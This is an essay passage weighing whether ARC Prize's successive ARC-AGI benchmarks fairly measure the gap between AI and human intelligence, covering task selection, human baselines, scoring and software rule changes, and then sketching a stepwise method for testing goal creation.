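A suspicious reader could say that ARC Prize invents a harder test whenever machines pass the last one. The technical paper for the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), could be read as supporting this, since it says that the series measures the gap between current AI and human-level general intelligence, and that this gap is "definitionally a moving target". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that an important characteristic of the puzzles is that they stay hard for AI but easy for people.

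Choosing tasks because AI fails at them can exaggerate the gap between AI and people. Suppose people can solve 950 of 1,000 possible tasks and an AI can solve 900, and that 80 of the tasks are ones people can solve but the AI can't. On a test made of only those 80, people would score 100% and the AI 0%, although the AI is only five percentage points behind across all 1,000. ARC Prize didn't select games this directly. Its main rules for accepting a game were that people could win it and that random play almost never could. But choosing a *type* of task because AI is bad at it has a similar, milder effect.

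The human score can also mislead, because the typical person fails many of the games that count as solved. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for leading AI. The 100% means that at least two people beat each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which people finished 145, or 42%.

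There is also a strong case that the revision was honest. ARC Prize has kept the same definition of general intelligence, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also had a good reason to replace the grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the colours. The model had evidently seen many such puzzles in training, so its score no longer measured how well it dealt with something new.

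ARC Prize also made testable predictions, one of which was wrong. It expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to win the games. GPT-6 Astra's low action counts in September contradicted this, and ARC Prize acknowledged the mistake. It had said at the launch that a top score wouldn't prove general intelligence, so a failure counts against a system more than a success counts in its favour. This is reasonable for a test of something necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, provided that the testers say so beforehand, as ARC Prize did.

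Some of the rules changed after the launch. A level's score is the ratio of the human baseline to the AI's number of actions, squared, so a system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. The baseline was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best player. In April ARC Prize switched to the median player, because one lucky run could set an unfair standard. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15, an AI that takes 20 now scores 56% instead of 25%. In practice the change raised scores by about half a percentage point. ARC Prize made it while the leading models still scored close to zero, so it is unlikely to have been meant to favour any of them.

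The change of software is more debatable. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test disadvantaged its model by not letting it keep its earlier reasoning. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that software built for the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair. ARC Prize now publishes results with both its standard software and each company's own.

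The choice of software makes a large difference. In December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard software with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. With OpenAI's own software, Astra became the first model to reach 100%. Bridgman would say that these are two concepts, and ARC Prize more or less agrees, since it says the two set-ups are for answering different questions. Publishing both results is a good solution because it lets readers see how much the result depends on a choice that ARC Prize made after seeing some of the scores.

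Both readings of the series are partly right, because they concern different claims. ARC Prize set out to find what AI still can't do, so it has to keep changing the test. But a score near zero at a launch is poor evidence that AI is far behind people in general, since the designers looked for a weakness. The versions also don't form a single scale. ARC Prize says that the first two measured "passive fluid intelligence" and that the third measures adapting to new environments. The fourth, which it plans to launch in early 2027, is about inventing new ideas. Most people find that hard too, so it may be difficult to keep that version easy for humans.

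### A provisional test of goal creation

*ARC-AGI-3* already lists one form of creating goals, which it calls goal-setting, among the four parts of what its benchmark measures. It defines goal-setting as the ability to identify "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". But each game in the benchmark has a winning condition that its designers chose, so the player has to discover that goal instead of creating one. The score also combines all four parts, so it can't show how good a system is at goal-setting.

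A tester who wants to measure creating goals more directly could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose one ability and say what it excludes.** She picks problem finding, and defines it for now as finding a question in a set of data whose answer would surprise experts. Repeating a question from the instructions doesn't count. Bean and colleagues recommend such exclusions when nobody agrees on a definition.
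2. **Collect clear cases.** These do the job that fire and snow did for the thermoscope. She takes ten questions that led to important discoveries, and ten pointless ones, such as what the third digit is in row 412. She picks discoveries too recent for the systems to have learned about them in training.
3. **Measure in two different ways.** Twenty experts predict the answer to each question, and her first measure is how many of them get it wrong. For the second, other experts rate how much they would like to know the answer, without knowing who or what asked the question.
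4. **Write down what would count as failure.** She decides that a measure fails if it doesn't put the good questions above the pointless ones in at least 90 of the 100 possible pairs. She also says how strongly she expects the two measures to correlate.
5. **Revise on one set of data and test on another.** She can change the definition as often as she likes while using the first set. She then fixes it, and bases her claims about the systems only on the second.
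6. **Number the versions.** If she changes the definition later, she rescores every system and keeps the old scores available.

Her first measure will probably fail at the fourth step. Hardly any expert can guess the third digit in row 412, so asking for it counts as an extremely surprising question. Surprise therefore isn't enough, and version 2 of the definition should also require that experts want to know the answer. She learns about problem finding by testing a bad definition of it, much as instrument makers learned about boiling by trying to use it as a fixed point.

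Version 2 could fail too. Experienced researchers could barely agree about AI safety proposals, and her experts may do no better when they rate questions. If so, she shouldn't publish a ranking of the systems. She could report that the ratings don't yet give a usable measure, and then find out whether the experts disagree because the instructions were unclear or because they value different things. Better instructions would help only in the first case.
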